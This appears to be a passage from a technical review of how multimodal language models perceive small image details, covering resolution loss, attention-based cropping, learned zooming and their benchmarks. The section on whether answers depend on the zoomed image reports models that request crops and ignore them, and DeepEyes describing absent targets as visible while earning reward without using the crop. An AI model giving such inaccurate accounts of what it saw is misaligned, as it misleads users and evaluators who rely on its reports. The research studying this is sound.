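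Finding the word takes less detail than reading it, because a band of light and dark strokes is enough to show that a sign has text on it. Shi, Pei and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *Region-Level Policy Optimization for Fine-grained MLLM Perception*, using Qwen3.5-4B on ZoomBench, a set of questions about small details. The model gave a box for the relevant region, then answered from a crop of that box, limited to 128 image tokens. The researchers kept 238 questions that the model answered correctly this way but could not answer without an image. They then used fewer tokens for either the scene, where the model found the region, or the crop, from which it answered.

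For the same loss of correct answers, the model could handle three to four times as much compression when finding the region as when reading it. In one example, it still drew the right box with 1/25 of the tokens, but misread the crop with 1/9. The exact ratio depends on the set-up. A loose box works as long as it contains the answer, and the 128-token limit left the crop with little more detail than the model needed to read it.

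### Accuracy falls with the size of the text

Zhang and colleagues (2025) grouped their TextVQA questions by how much of the image the evidence box covers. The box covers under 0.5% of the image in the small group (773 questions), 0.5% to 5% in the medium group (2,411) and 5% or more in the large group (1,186).

The researchers then tested whether size itself caused the errors. They cut out the smallest square containing the annotated box, resized it to the model's input size and gave it to the model along with the full image. The table shows accuracy in percent without and with this crop. All five models date from 2023 or 2024.

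| Model | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 12.1 → 55.8 | 19.6 → 52.0 | 36.3 → 45.7 |
| InstructBLIP | 21.8 → 69.6 | 30.6 → 61.6 | 45.3 → 53.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.4 → 70.0 | 47.7 → 65.4 | 50.7 → 57.0 |
| Qwen-VL | 56.4 → 70.4 | 65.1 → 75.5 | 68.6 → 71.1 |
| GPT-4o | 65.8 → 75.6 | 72.8 → 81.3 | 69.2 → 71.7 |

Without the crop, every model did worse on small text than on large text. The crop helped most where the text was small, raising LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by 31 points on small text and 6 points on large text.

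With the crop, four of the five models did better on small text than on large text. If the two groups of questions differed only in text size, cropping should have made accuracy on them about equal, so the questions about large text were probably harder for other reasons. Comparing the groups without crops may therefore understate how much size matters.

The benefit of cropping also depends on how researchers draw the boxes. In the 2023 study that preceded this one, Zhang and colleagues used the same cutoffs but counted 2,822 questions as small, so their boxes must have been different. Cropping to those boxes raised BLIP-2's accuracy on these questions only from 19.9% to 32.1%.

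### Small details in current models

Newer models accept much larger images, but the services that run them still shrink many photographs. Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, gave seven models an eye exam. Each image showed a random five-character code on a plain gray background, with a thick red ring around it so that finding the code was easy. The researchers then estimated how tall the capital letters had to be, in pixels of the original image, for a model to read half the codes exactly:

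| Model | 1,024 pixels wide | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 6.5 | 12.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 8.1 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high setting | 4.2 | 4.4 | 7.5 | 13.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, high setting | 4.2 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 | 15.1 |

Sonnet could read letters about 4 pixels tall in the smallest images, although each of its image tokens covers 28 by 28 pixels. A good encoder can therefore make out letters far smaller than a patch. LLaVA-1.5's trouble with small words comes from its encoder and training as well as from its grid.

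On the larger images, most of the increase comes from shrinking. Claude's normal setting keeps 1.74 times as many pixels per side of the largest image as an older setting does, so if shrinking were the only cause, letters would have to be 1.74 times as tall under the older setting. The measured ratios were 1.73 for Haiku and 1.78 for Sonnet. The match was less exact on images 4,096 pixels wide, where the ratio was about 1.55 for both.

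Image shrinking cannot explain all of Qwen's results. The service that runs Qwen does not shrink the three smaller image sizes, yet the letter height Qwen needed for reading still rose from 5.4 to 9.0 pixels across those sizes.

Vohra and Xu also asked 601 multiple-choice questions about small objects in real photographs. When they cut each photograph into four or nine overlapping tiles and sent all of them with an overview, the accuracy of the Claude and Gemini models rose by 11 to 15 points. The models received every tile, so the tiling gave them no hint about where the evidence was.

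The shrinking of photographs explains only part of this gain. Tiling added about 17 points for both Haiku and Sonnet on questions about photographs that the service had shrunk, but it still added 12.2 points for Haiku and 5.3 for Sonnet on questions about the 304 photographs that Claude received at full size.

When detail was missing, the Gemini models gave confident wrong answers more often than the Claude models did. Vohra and Xu looked at questions that a model got right with tiles but wrong with the whole photograph. Both the Claude and Gemini models answered about half the time that they could not tell. In all the other cases, the Gemini models gave a wrong answer with a stated confidence of at least 70 out of 100. These answers made up 43% to 48% of the total for Gemini, compared with 5% to 9% for Claude. A confident wrong answer is therefore not evidence that the detail was legible.

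### A coarse view and a close view of the same object

InternVL-3.5 receives each large image twice, as detailed tiles and as a shrunken copy of the whole. Schaumlöffel and colleagues used this to compare what coarse and fine detail contribute. They replaced an object's tokens with average ones in the tiles, in the shrunken copy or in both, and measured how well the model located and recognized the object. The figures are accuracies in percent:

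| Where the object's tokens were replaced | Locating the object | Recognizing it |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 72.6 | 83.3 |
| Tiles only | 62.9 | 76.7 |
| Shrunken copy only | 36.2 | 73.8 |
| Both | 11.3 | 33.2 |

The coarse copy mattered far more than the tiles for locating objects, which fits Shi and colleagues' finding that a model can find a region without seeing much detail. Either view was usually enough for recognizing objects.

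Schaumlöffel and colleagues report that localization of small objects fell by 64.8% without the shrunken copy's tokens and by 54.3% without the tiles' tokens. For large objects, it fell by 26.1% without the copy's tokens and rose by 6.5% without the tiles'. They conclude that the shrunken copy mainly supplies the location, while the tiles mainly help the model recognize small objects. But the 54.3% drop suggests that locating a small enough object also requires fine detail.

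The result for small objects probably rests on few examples. The researchers counted an object as small if its box covered less than 32 by 32 pixels, but they had already excluded objects covering less than 0.4% of the image. An object can meet both conditions only if its image has fewer than 256,000 pixels, and many photographs in the dataset are larger. Also, only one of the experiment's two views contains the object, and this conflict between the views may account for some of the errors.

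### What encoders and projectors discard

Even if the resized image still contains a detail, the encoder may not pass it on. In *How Well Can Vision Language Models See Image Details?* (2024), Gou, Felemban and colleagues trained models to predict an image's pixel values. The predictions remained imprecise when they trained only the projector and the language model, but became significantly more precise when they also trained the encoder.

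This suggests that the encoder is the bottleneck. Its original output either lacked the exact color values or held them in a form that the rest of the model could not learn to decode. The same training also raised cumulative IoU by an average of 10.2 points when the models outlined objects described in text. However, a model can read a word without the exact color of each pixel, so poor pixel predictions do not show that the encoder has lost the detail needed to identify letters.

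The projector can lose detail too. *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) measures this loss patch by patch and, in one example, links a wrong answer to losses in particular patches. The example comes from VizWiz, a dataset of questions blind people asked about their own photographs. LLaVA-1.5's language model gets image information only from the projector's output, so it cannot recover a detail the projector drops unless a neighboring token also carries it.

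### What else a crop changes

Zhang and colleagues' cropping experiment shows that the model can answer many of these questions when the evidence is larger. They took the gain from cropping as proof that small size causes the errors, but a crop changes several things at once, so the experiment does not establish that the original image tokens lacked the detail.

For the six-letter word, the crop would be a square of 108 by 108 original pixels, enlarged to 336 by 336. The word would then cover 192 patches instead of two and a half. Part of this increase comes from restoring pixels lost in the first resizing, which had shrunk the word to a width of 38 pixels. The rest comes from stretching the 108 original pixels over more patches, which adds no information.

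The crop also leaves out the rest of the scene, which might otherwise distract the model. It gives the model the evidence a second time and adds image tokens to the input. Because it comes from the annotated box, it also identifies the relevant region for the model.

Irrelevant crops can test whether extra tokens alone improve accuracy. In *Look Where It Counts* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answered 70.4% of questions about objects' attributes without a crop, 71.4% with a random crop and 68.7% with a crop from the center. With a crop that the paper's method selected as relevant, it answered 85.2% correctly. The content of the crop clearly matters, but the relevant crop both enlarged the detail and hinted at where to look, so this comparison can't separate the two effects.

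To separate those effects, researchers need a crop that adds no detail, with the same pixels that the encoder received the first time, at the same size. Such a crop still repeats the evidence, isolates it and points to it. If it worked as well as an ordinary crop, missing detail could not be the reason that cropping helps.

### Crops at unchanged detail

In *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this control on three models. They shrank images by different amounts and collected 2,753 wrong answers that a crop from the original image corrected but a crop of a random region did not. They then tried weaker kinds of help on the same questions. An answer counted as corrected only if the right answer became more probable than all the alternatives combined.

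The table shows the percentage of these errors that each kind of help corrected on V* and ZoomBench, for images that had lost at least half their pixels. The figures in brackets are for the same operation applied to a random region.

| Help given to the model | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The region's original image tokens, repeated | 4 (1) | 9 (4) | 8 (1) |
| The image with everything outside the region masked | 23 (9) | 38 (15) | 32 (15) |
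| A crop at unchanged detail | 20 (2) | 27 (4) | 21 (2) |
| The same crop, enlarged | 67 (1) | 65 (2) | 74 (2) |

Cropping the image without adding detail corrected a fifth to a quarter of the errors. The model already had enough detail to answer those questions, so a gain from cropping would have been misleading evidence that detail was missing.

Enlarging that crop corrected about two thirds of the errors or more, although the encoder had already received all its pixels. Extra tokens do not explain the difference. In InternVL3, a small crop fills one tile, and so uses the same number of tokens, whether or not it is enlarged, yet enlarging it raised the share of corrected errors from 21% to 74%.

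In a question about the color of a bag, the purple was already visible in the small crop, but Qwen2.5-VL answered correctly only after the researchers enlarged the same pixels eightfold per side. In another image, the model identified a spider on a sail as a bird until it received the original pixels, so in that case the first resizing had removed the needed detail.

How often a model needs the original pixels depends on how much the image has shrunk:

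| Dataset | About 17 times fewer pixels | About 4 times fewer pixels |
|---|---|---|
| V* | 23% | 12% |
| ZoomBench | 41% | 23% |
| TextVQA | 50% | 23% |

These shares are upper limits, because stronger enlargement corrected some of the remaining errors. But for text, enlargement stopped helping at about four times the original size per side. At the strongest shrinking, 27% to 35% of the TextVQA errors needed the original pixels at any enlargement, compared with 6% to 17% on V*. Blurring can make a letter impossible to recover but doesn't remove the color of a bag.

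LLaVA-1.5 shrinks an average TextVQA image to about an eighth of its pixels. With similar shrinking, the two Qwen models needed the original pixels to correct about a third of the errors. If LLaVA-1.5 behaves similarly, its large gain from cropping comes partly from restored pixels and partly from spreading the same pixels over more patches.

Enlargement helped even when the images had not been shrunk. On V* at full resolution, a crop added no pixels but still raised the two Qwen models' accuracy by 11 and 15 points. Together with Vohra and Xu's results for photographs that Claude received whole, this suggests that encoders have trouble with small objects even when no pixels have been lost.

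Ge and colleagues conclude that most of the errors did not come from missing pixels, but this does not mean that the image tokens contained the detail. The encoder could have received the purple pixels and still produced tokens that did not record the color. Repeating the tokens had little success, which fits this account but does not prove it, because a model that failed to use the information once could fail again when given the same tokens. Probing the tokens themselves is necessary to tell whether they lacked the information or the model failed to use it.

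### Distracting backgrounds

In *HiDe*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that cropping helps mainly because it removes the background. When they enlarged whole V* images for Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, they found no stable gain in accuracy, and sometimes a drop on questions about several objects. When they kept the image size fixed and masked more and more of the background, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rose steadily. Trimming the blank areas raised it further.

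Enlarging a whole image also enlarges the background and adds thousands of tokens unrelated to the question. Ge and colleagues enlarged only the relevant region, which is a cleaner test of whether size matters. Masking is also confounded, because a mask drawn around the annotated box shows the model where the evidence is.

The two results also apply to different conditions. In Ge and colleagues' experiments, masking and crops at unchanged detail corrected 29% to 41% of the V* errors when images were heavily shrunk, but most of the errors when images were near full resolution. Background is therefore a plausible main cause of errors when a model receives a large image whole. The background may not need to contain distracting objects, since Qwen3.8-27B needed taller letters on larger images even when the background was plain gray and the service had not shrunk the images.

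*Exploring Perceptual Limitation of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports controlled tests that varied an object's size, image quality and position, and the presence of distracting objects. Each of the four factors could lower accuracy independently.

### Errors that remain after a perfect crop

Ge and colleagues use annotated regions in their main experiments, which means assuming that the model has found the right place. They also tested boxes that the models wrote themselves, on images with 17 times fewer pixels. These boxes covered the center of the target for only 19% to 62% of the questions, and 33% to 78% of the errors that a perfect crop had corrected were not corrected by any kind of help using them. On heavily shrunken images, finding the region may be a larger obstacle than reading it. However, written boxes can understate what a model finds,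 as LLaVA-1.5's did on RefCOCOg.

Even with an annotated crop, LLaVA-1.5 got 30% of the questions in Zhang and colleagues' "small" group wrong, and GPT-4o got 24% wrong. Some of these answers may be acceptable even though they differ from the annotators'.

The share of questions that models still get wrong with a crop varies widely between datasets. With a perfect crop, Ge and colleagues' models answered 91% to 95% of the V* questions correctly. On ZoomBench at full resolution, the crop raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy only from 42.8% to 53.8%. Crops also turned right answers into wrong ones on 2% to 6% of the questions.

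A tight crop can remove context that the question needs. In *Look Where It Counts*, crops of the annotated boxes gave 72.4% accuracy on questions about relative position, while the crops that the paper's method selected gave 80.3%. The paper attributes the lower accuracy to the loss of the surrounding scene.

Lack of context is less likely to explain the errors in Zhang and colleagues' large group, because the model kept the full image and the question was about text. The evidence in this group filled at least 25 of LLaVA-1.5's patches before cropping and many more afterwards, yet 43% of the answers were still wrong. Coarse detail is unlikely to explain most of these errors unless the boxes contained lines of much smaller print.

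## Cropping and zooming into the region the model attends to

Cropping an image around the annotated evidence corrects many wrong answers, but new photographs have no annotations. The model's attention often falls near the right place, so Zhang and colleagues developed ViCrop, which uses that attention to choose the crop and requires no training.

### How ViCrop chooses a crop

1. Run the model on the image and the question, and make an importance map with one value for each image patch.
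2. Slide square windows of six sizes over the map. For each size, find the position where the values inside the window have the largest sum.
3. Compare each of these sums with the average sum when the window moves slightly to the side, up or down. Keep the window that stands out most from its neighbors.
4. Cut this window out of the original image, resize it to the model's input size and encode it.
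5. Append the crop's image tokens to those of the full image, and let the model answer.

The third step is needed because a larger window usually has a larger sum. If a window is much bigger than the object, the object stays inside when the window moves, so the sum barely changes. The sum also barely changes when a small window moves in the middle of a large bright area. Moving the window lowers the sum most when the window fits the bright area closely.

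The importance map has three versions. The first, relative attention, requires a second run of the model with a generic instruction.

The second version replaces this run with the gradient weighting that the researchers had earlier applied to BLIP-2's attention. Let $v$ be the logarithm of the probability of the token that the model most favors as the start of its answer. The importance of patch $j$, with attention weight $A_j$, is then

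$$\tilde{A}_j = A_j \cdot \max\left(0, \frac{\partial v}{\partial A_j}\right)$$

Without using attention, the third version measures how strongly each pixel affects $v$, filters out flat areas, and averages the result over each patch. Both gradient versions depend on the model's current top answer. If that answer is wrong, the map may highlight whatever supports it.

For LLaVA-1.5, the windows are 336 to 672 original pixels wide, so a crop can restore lost pixels but never magnifies the image beyond its original resolution. The six-letter word that covered two and a half patches would cover about 20 in the smallest window, compared with 192 in a tight crop around the word.

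### Results on LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP

Zhang and colleagues tested ViCrop on seven datasets. The table gives accuracy in percent for five of them. The questions in DocVQA are about scanned documents, and those in GQA are mostly about large objects.

| Dataset | LLaVA-1.5, no crop | Relative attention | Gradient-weighted | InstructBLIP, no crop | Relative attention | Gradient-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
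| TextVQA | 47.8 | 55.2 | 56.1 | 33.5 | 45.4 | 45.7 |
| V* | 42.4 | 62.3 | 57.1 | 35.6 | 42.4 | 37.7 |
| POPE | 85.3 | 87.3 | 87.0 | 84.9 | 86.6 | 87.0 |
| DocVQA | 16.0 | 19.6 | 19.8 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 10.8 |
| GQA | 60.5 | 61.0 | 61.0 | 49.4 | 49.8 | 50.3 |

Accuracy improved most on small details and did not fall on large objects. Using pixel gradients to choose the crop helped less, raising LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on TextVQA to 51.7%. Crops chosen with outside tools raised it to 49.4% at best.

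ViCrop still adds less than half the accuracy that a perfect crop can. Averaged over the three size groups, crops around the annotated text raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on TextVQA from about 47% to 64%, and InstructBLIP's from about 33% to 61%. The question sets differ slightly, but ViCrop's gains of 8 and 12 points are clearly smaller. Some of its crops miss the text, and others probably include the text but leave it too small to read.

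The researchers say that cropping helps LLaVA-1.5 more than InstructBLIP, whose language model was never trained to use image tokens. This is true on V*, but InstructBLIP gained more on TextVQA.

Making the relative attention map and choosing the crop took about 1.2 seconds for LLaVA-1.5 on a GPU, the time it takes to generate seven tokens. This time does not grow with the length of the answer.

The choice of layer mattered little in these models. Zhang and colleagues had picked one layer using a small set of TextVQA questions. With relative attention, averaging over all layers instead changed TextVQA accuracy by +0.3 points for LLaVA-1.5 and −1.0 for InstructBLIP. With gradient-weighted attention, the changes were +0.2 and −0.7. Zhang and colleagues mention a drop of about 3.5 points for the gradient-weighted version in the paper's text, but their table does not show it.

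ViCrop also helped LLaVA-NeXT, but by only 3.5 points on TextVQA and 3.7 on V*. This successor accepts larger images, so it starts with more detail and has less to gain from a crop.

### When the image is too coarse to find the object

On V*, LLaVA-1.5 reached 62.3% accuracy when Zhang and colleagues cut each image into blocks smaller than 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, made a relative attention map for each block, and joined the maps before choosing a crop window. With a single map of the whole image, accuracy was 47.6%.

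In both cases, the model answered from the full image and one crop. The blocks affected only the choice of crop, so the difference of 15 points, or 28 questions, comes from the crop's location.

An average V* image splits into about six blocks. One patch covers about 94 original pixels per side when the model processes the whole image, but about 33 when it processes a single block. An object 60 pixels wide therefore grows from two thirds of a patch to almost two patches, which may be enough for the model to find it.

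The claim that models attend to the right region even when they answer wrongly held up well on TextVQA, where the images are smaller, but less well on V*, where LLaVA-1.5's ordinary attention map often failed to lead to the object. Lost detail can prevent a model from finding the region as well as from reading it. Processing an image in separate blocks also amounts to a search, because the model processes each part at higher resolution before it answers.

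The blocks did not help InstructBLIP consistently. They raised its accuracy from 38.7% to 42.4% with relative attention but lowered it from 42.4% to 37.7% with gradient-weighted attention. These changes amount to only seven and nine questions.

### Crops that miss or mislead

Zhang and colleagues found that ViCrop had particular trouble with counting and with relations between objects, because it can zoom into only one region. A crop that shows four of nine people makes those four clearer but does not help the model count all nine.

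*LookWise* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows similar failures. In a question about a steel ladder and a wagon, the attention map covered the ladder but missed the wagon. In another about a child, attention drifted to an adult who stood out more.

Even a well-placed crop can turn a right answer into a wrong one. A model was asked what is prohibited when driving on a street, and it correctly answered "speeding" from the full image. When it was then given a crop of a road sign reading "20 ZONE" and "SLOW DOWN", it changed its answer to "slow down". The crop made the text easier to read, but the model copied the words instead of making the inference the question required.

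### Deciding when to crop and where

LookWise, the method that Shen and colleagues propose, tries to avoid both problems. The model first answers from the full image. Its confidence $C$ is the average probability that it gave to the $T$ tokens of this answer:

$$C = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t)$$

If $C$ reaches a threshold, the model keeps its answer. Otherwise, it receives a crop and answers again.

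The researchers justified this rule by comparing questions on which a crop raised the model's confidence with questions on which it did not. The first group started with lower confidence. This is weak evidence that cropping helps uncertain answers, because an answer with 99% confidence has almost no room to rise, so the groups would differ somewhat in starting confidence even if the crops were useless.

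The effect on accuracy is better evidence. On A-OKVQA, a dataset that requires general knowledge, Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered 71.4% of the questions correctly without crops, 72.0% when it always received a crop, and 73.1% when the confidence rule decided whether to crop. The rule cropped only 32% of the images and halved the running time, but its threshold was tuned for the dataset. A fixed threshold of 0.96 gave 72.2% and avoided only a tenth of the crops.

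On V*, the rule corrected one more answer out of 191 and did not save time. It also cannot help when a model is confidently wrong, as the Gemini models often were about details they could not make out.

To choose where to crop, LookWise first prompts the model to name the objects in the question. For "What kind of animal is on the red sign?", the target is "red sign". It then prompts the model with "where is the red sign" and takes the attention from the target words to the image. A question about two objects produces two attention maps and two boxes, which LookWise merges into one region. For counting questions, it keeps several separate high-attention areas and removes boxes that largely overlap.

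LookWise also changes how the window is chosen. For a window of size $r$ that covers $w_r$ by $h_r$ patches, its sharpness is

$$\Delta_r = \frac{V_{\max} - \mathrm{mean}(V_{\mathrm{adj}})}{w_r \times h_r}$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest sum of attention for that size and $V_{\mathrm{adj}}$ are the sums in the four neighboring windows. ViCrop uses only the numerator. Suppose that the numerator is 4 for a window of 5 by 5 patches and 6 for one of 10 by 10. ViCrop picks the larger window, while LookWise picks the smaller one, with a sharpness of 0.16 against 0.06.

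The table compares accuracy in percent. HR-Bench has images in two sizes, 4K and 8K. ZoomEye is a slower method that repeatedly splits the image and asks the model about the parts.

| Model | Method | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | No crop | 48.7 | 36.1 | 32.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | ViCrop, rerun | 56.0 | 44.4 | 37.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | LookWise | 62.8 | 47.4 | 42.0 |
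| LLaVA-1.5-7B | ZoomEye | 83.3 | 49.9 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | No crop | 75.9 | 67.5 | 58.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | ViCrop, rerun | 75.9 | 66.4 | 64.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | LookWise | 86.4 | 73.3 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | ZoomEye | 89.0 | 70.1 | 68.4 |

With LLaVA-1.5, LookWise answers only one more V* question correctly than ViCrop, for which Zhang and colleagues reported 62.3%. The improvement for Qwen2.5-VL-3B is 20 questions, and nearly all of it came from choosing a better region.

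ZoomEye remained ahead of LookWise on V*, although it took about four times as long on HR-Bench 8K. Shen and colleagues attribute its lead to questions about objects that are far apart, because LookWise's tight boxes can remove the context that shows how the objects relate. But if two objects are in opposite corners, merging their boxes produces a region that covers almost the whole image, and cropping to it adds hardly any detail.

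Other methods change the map or the decision to crop:

- *Head-Aware Visual Cropping* (2026) builds its map from selected attention heads, using how concentrated their attention is and how much they affect the prediction.
- *Beyond Static Cropping* (2026) adapts the choice of layer to the input.
- *Q-Zoom* (2026) trains a component to predict the relevant region. In three comparisons, it raised V* accuracy by 7 to 20 points.
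- *Learning to Look Again* (2026) trains a separate component to decide when to add a crop. This raised LLaVA-1.5's average over six benchmarks by 9.8 points.

The choice of layer may matter more in newer models than it did in LLaVA-1.5. *InCue* (2026) tuned ViCrop for Qwen2.5-VL-7B by trying 29 to 42 combinations of layer and crop size on each of three benchmarks. Layer 19 was better than the default, layer 17, on all three. A poor default layer could be one reason ViCrop did not help Qwen2.5-VL-3B on V* in Shen and colleagues' test.

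### Models that learn to zoom

In 2025, OpenAI introduced o3, a model that could crop and zoom into an image while it reasoned. OpenAI called this "thinking with images" but did not disclose how the model learned it. *DeepEyes* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for training an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to do the same.

DeepEyes chooses each crop by writing the coordinates of a box as text, rather than by using an attention map. Software cuts that box out of the original image and adds it to the input. The model can then answer or zoom again, up to six times during training.

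Zheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries each question several times and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. The reward for an attempt $\tau$ was

$$R(\tau) = R_{\mathrm{acc}}(\tau) + R_{\mathrm{format}}(\tau) + \mathbb{1}[R_{\mathrm{acc}}(\tau) > 0]\, R_{\mathrm{tool}}(\tau)$$

The first term rewards a right answer, and the second rewards the correct format. The last is a bonus for zooming at least once, given only if the answer is right. Without the bonus, the model soon stopped zooming. A bonus for zooming whether or not the answer was right kept the model zooming a little but gave lower accuracy.

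The model first zoomed often and in the wrong places, then often and more accurately, and finally less often but still accurately. Its accuracy on V* rose from 71.2% to 90.1%.

Most of this gain did not require zooming. Zheng and colleagues also trained the model on the same data to reason only in text, and it reached 88.5% on V*, three fewer correct answers than with zooming. But on HR-Bench 8K, the model trained to reason only in text scored 60.8%, while the one trained with zooming scored 72.6%. Images in HR-Bench 8K average 39 million pixels, about ten times as many as those in V*, so the model probably cannot receive them at full detail without zooming.

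### Whether the answer depends on the zoomed image

A model can request a crop and then answer without using it. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* by replacing every requested crop with a random part of the same image. The first three columns of figures are accuracies on V*, in percent. The last is the percentage of runs with random crops that reached the limit on the number of zooms.

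| Model | No zoom | Zoom | Random crops | Reached the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | 0 |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 | 0 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 | 50.3 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 | 59.2 |

On V*, DeepEyes did equally well with real crops, random crops or no crops, so zooming contributed little to its accuracy. Mini-o3 and the two Qwen3-VL models did respond to the crops. They often detected that a random crop did not match their request and repeated the request until they ran out of attempts. Forcing them to answer at that point only partly restored accuracy.

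The sharp drop in these three models' accuracy with random crops overstates how much they need to zoom. Without zooming, they answered 82% to 84% of the questions correctly. Random crops removed useful evidence, but they therefore also made the models miss questions they could have answered from the full image.

In *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced models' first crop with either a crop of the target object or a random crop without it, then checked what the models wrote about the replacement. DeepEyes described the target as visible in 98.8% of the crops that lacked it. CodeV made the opposite error, describing the target as not visible in 87.9% of the crops that contained it.

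When the researchers repeated DeepEyes' training, the first kind of error rose from 51.7% to 100%, while accuracy on V* without zooming rose from 71.9% to 83.3%. They suggest that these changes are connected because, as the model learns to answer more questions from the full image, it can earn the reward without using the crop.

The FaithTwI model trains on questions for which the correct crop still improves the current model's accuracy. Before reinforcement learning, it was also trained on 1,000 worked examples of how to zoom and respond to a crop. It described an absent target as visible in only 2.2% of cases. The worked examples reduced this error rate more than the question selection did. Without them the rate was 96.3%, compared with 7.4% without the question selection and a related reward.

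FaithTwI did benefit from zooming on very large images. It scored 77.3% on HR-Bench 8K with zoom and 71.5% without.

### What training improves besides zooming

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated learning to zoom from learning to answer in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B with a zoom tool and tested them with and without it at 21 points during training. Over 70% of the measured change also appeared when the tool was unavailable. Models trained without the tool reached almost the same accuracy when answering without zoom.

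Training also made the tool less harmful. Before training, describing the tool in the prompt without letting the model use it lowered average accuracy by 6 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 13 points for Qwen3-VL.

These results bear on why models fail after finding the right region. Ma and colleagues trained only the language model, so the image encoder's output for a given image stayed the same, yet the models answered more questions correctly after training. For those questions, the encoder had probably preserved enough information, and the language model learned to find, copy or report it better. Some of the gain could come from better guessing, so accuracy alone doesn't measure how much visual information the models had left unused.

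*Learning to Think with Images Faithfully* includes a similar case, ZwZ-7B, which learned from zoomed images during training but does not zoom when it answers. It scored 88.5% on V*, close to the 90.1% of the best zooming models with the same starting point.

### Scores on V* in 2026

The strongest models now answer almost every V* question correctly. *VisualNeedle* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored 97.4% with a crop tool, missing five of 191 questions.

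| System | How it gets detail | V* (%) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Full image only | 42.4 | Zhang and colleagues |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B with ViCrop | Attention-based crop | 62.3 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B with LookWise | Attention-based crop | 86.4 | Shen and colleagues |
| ZwZ-7B | Full image only | 88.5 | Zhao and colleagues |
| FaithTwI | Learned zoom | 90.1 | Zhao and colleagues |
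| Qwen3-VL-8B | Learned zoom | 91.1 | Wang and colleagues |
| o3 | Learned zoom | 95.7 | Zheng and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | Crop tool | 97.4 | *VisualNeedle* |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Crop tool | 97.4 | *VisualNeedle* |

Small differences between these scores mean little because the tests used different settings. DeepEyes, for example, scored 90.1% in its own paper, 85.6% in Zhao and colleagues' comparison and 83.3% in Wang and colleagues' test.

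Models can also score high on V* without zooming. When the tool returned only black images, Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored 84.3% and GPT-5.4 scored 75.9%. Without any image, GPT-5.4 scored 42.4%, the same as LLaVA-1.5 with the full image.

The VisualNeedle benchmark is a stricter test, with 300 open-ended questions about crowded scenes. Nearly all the evidence regions cover less than 1% of the image. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 16.3% without the crop tool, 56.0% with it, and 12.0% when the crops were black. Here the crops clearly supplied information the model needed. The majority answer of three people was right for 63.0% of the questions.

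### Whether a learned zoom uses the attention signal

ViCrop takes its crop directly from the model's internal map, while DeepEyes and similar models write the crop's coordinates. Those coordinates probably depend on attention too. DeepEyes started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which lost most of its ability to write correct boxes when Park and colleagues masked 20 heads that attend to the object. But training could have changed which heads matter, so researchers would need to test this by masking the heads in a model that has learned to zoom.

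Either way of choosing a crop can also fail when the other works. LLaVA-1.5, for example, often attended to the right place but wrote the wrong coordinates. Writing coordinates helps when the first attention map is too coarse, because the model can inspect one part of the image and then zoom again.

### Wrong answers after a correct zoom

Low resolution is not the only obstacle, since models often answer wrongly even after zooming into the evidence. On VisualNeedle, GPT-5.4 made at least one crop that contained the whole target in 77.0% of runs but answered correctly in only 31.2%. Even if every correct answer came from a run with such a crop, at least 59% of those runs ended in a wrong answer. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same calculation gives at least 28%.

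These figures do not prove that the models could read the evidence. A crop of half the image would count as containing the target, although the target might still be too small to read. On average, GPT-5.4 made about ten more crops after the first one that contained the target, so it may not have recognized that it had found the evidence.

Ma and colleagues inspected the crops themselves. They looked at questions that Qwen2.5-VL could not answer without zooming, either before or after training, and that it still got wrong with the tool available. In 271 of these 370 cases, the model did not zoom. The other 99 divided as follows:

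| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| The crop showed the wrong place | 52 |
| The crop was right and clear enough for a person, but the answer was wrong | 37 |
| The crop was right, but the target was still too small or unclear | 10 |

In 37 of the 47 cases with the right crop, the crop showed enough detail for a person to answer the question, but the model still failed. The encoder may not have preserved that detail in the crop's image tokens, or the language model may not have used it.

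## Information the model holds but does not report

Detail that survives in the image tokens can still be lost before it reaches the answer. For the exit sign, this explanation has three versions:

- The image tokens record the digits, but no attention head copies them to the position where the answer forms. A head may attend to the sign and copy only its location, as Gandikota and colleagues' binding heads did with panels.
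- A head copies the digits, but in a form that later layers do not turn into words.
- The digits reach the later layers and make the right number more probable, but a number that the model has learned to expect on such signs is more probable still.

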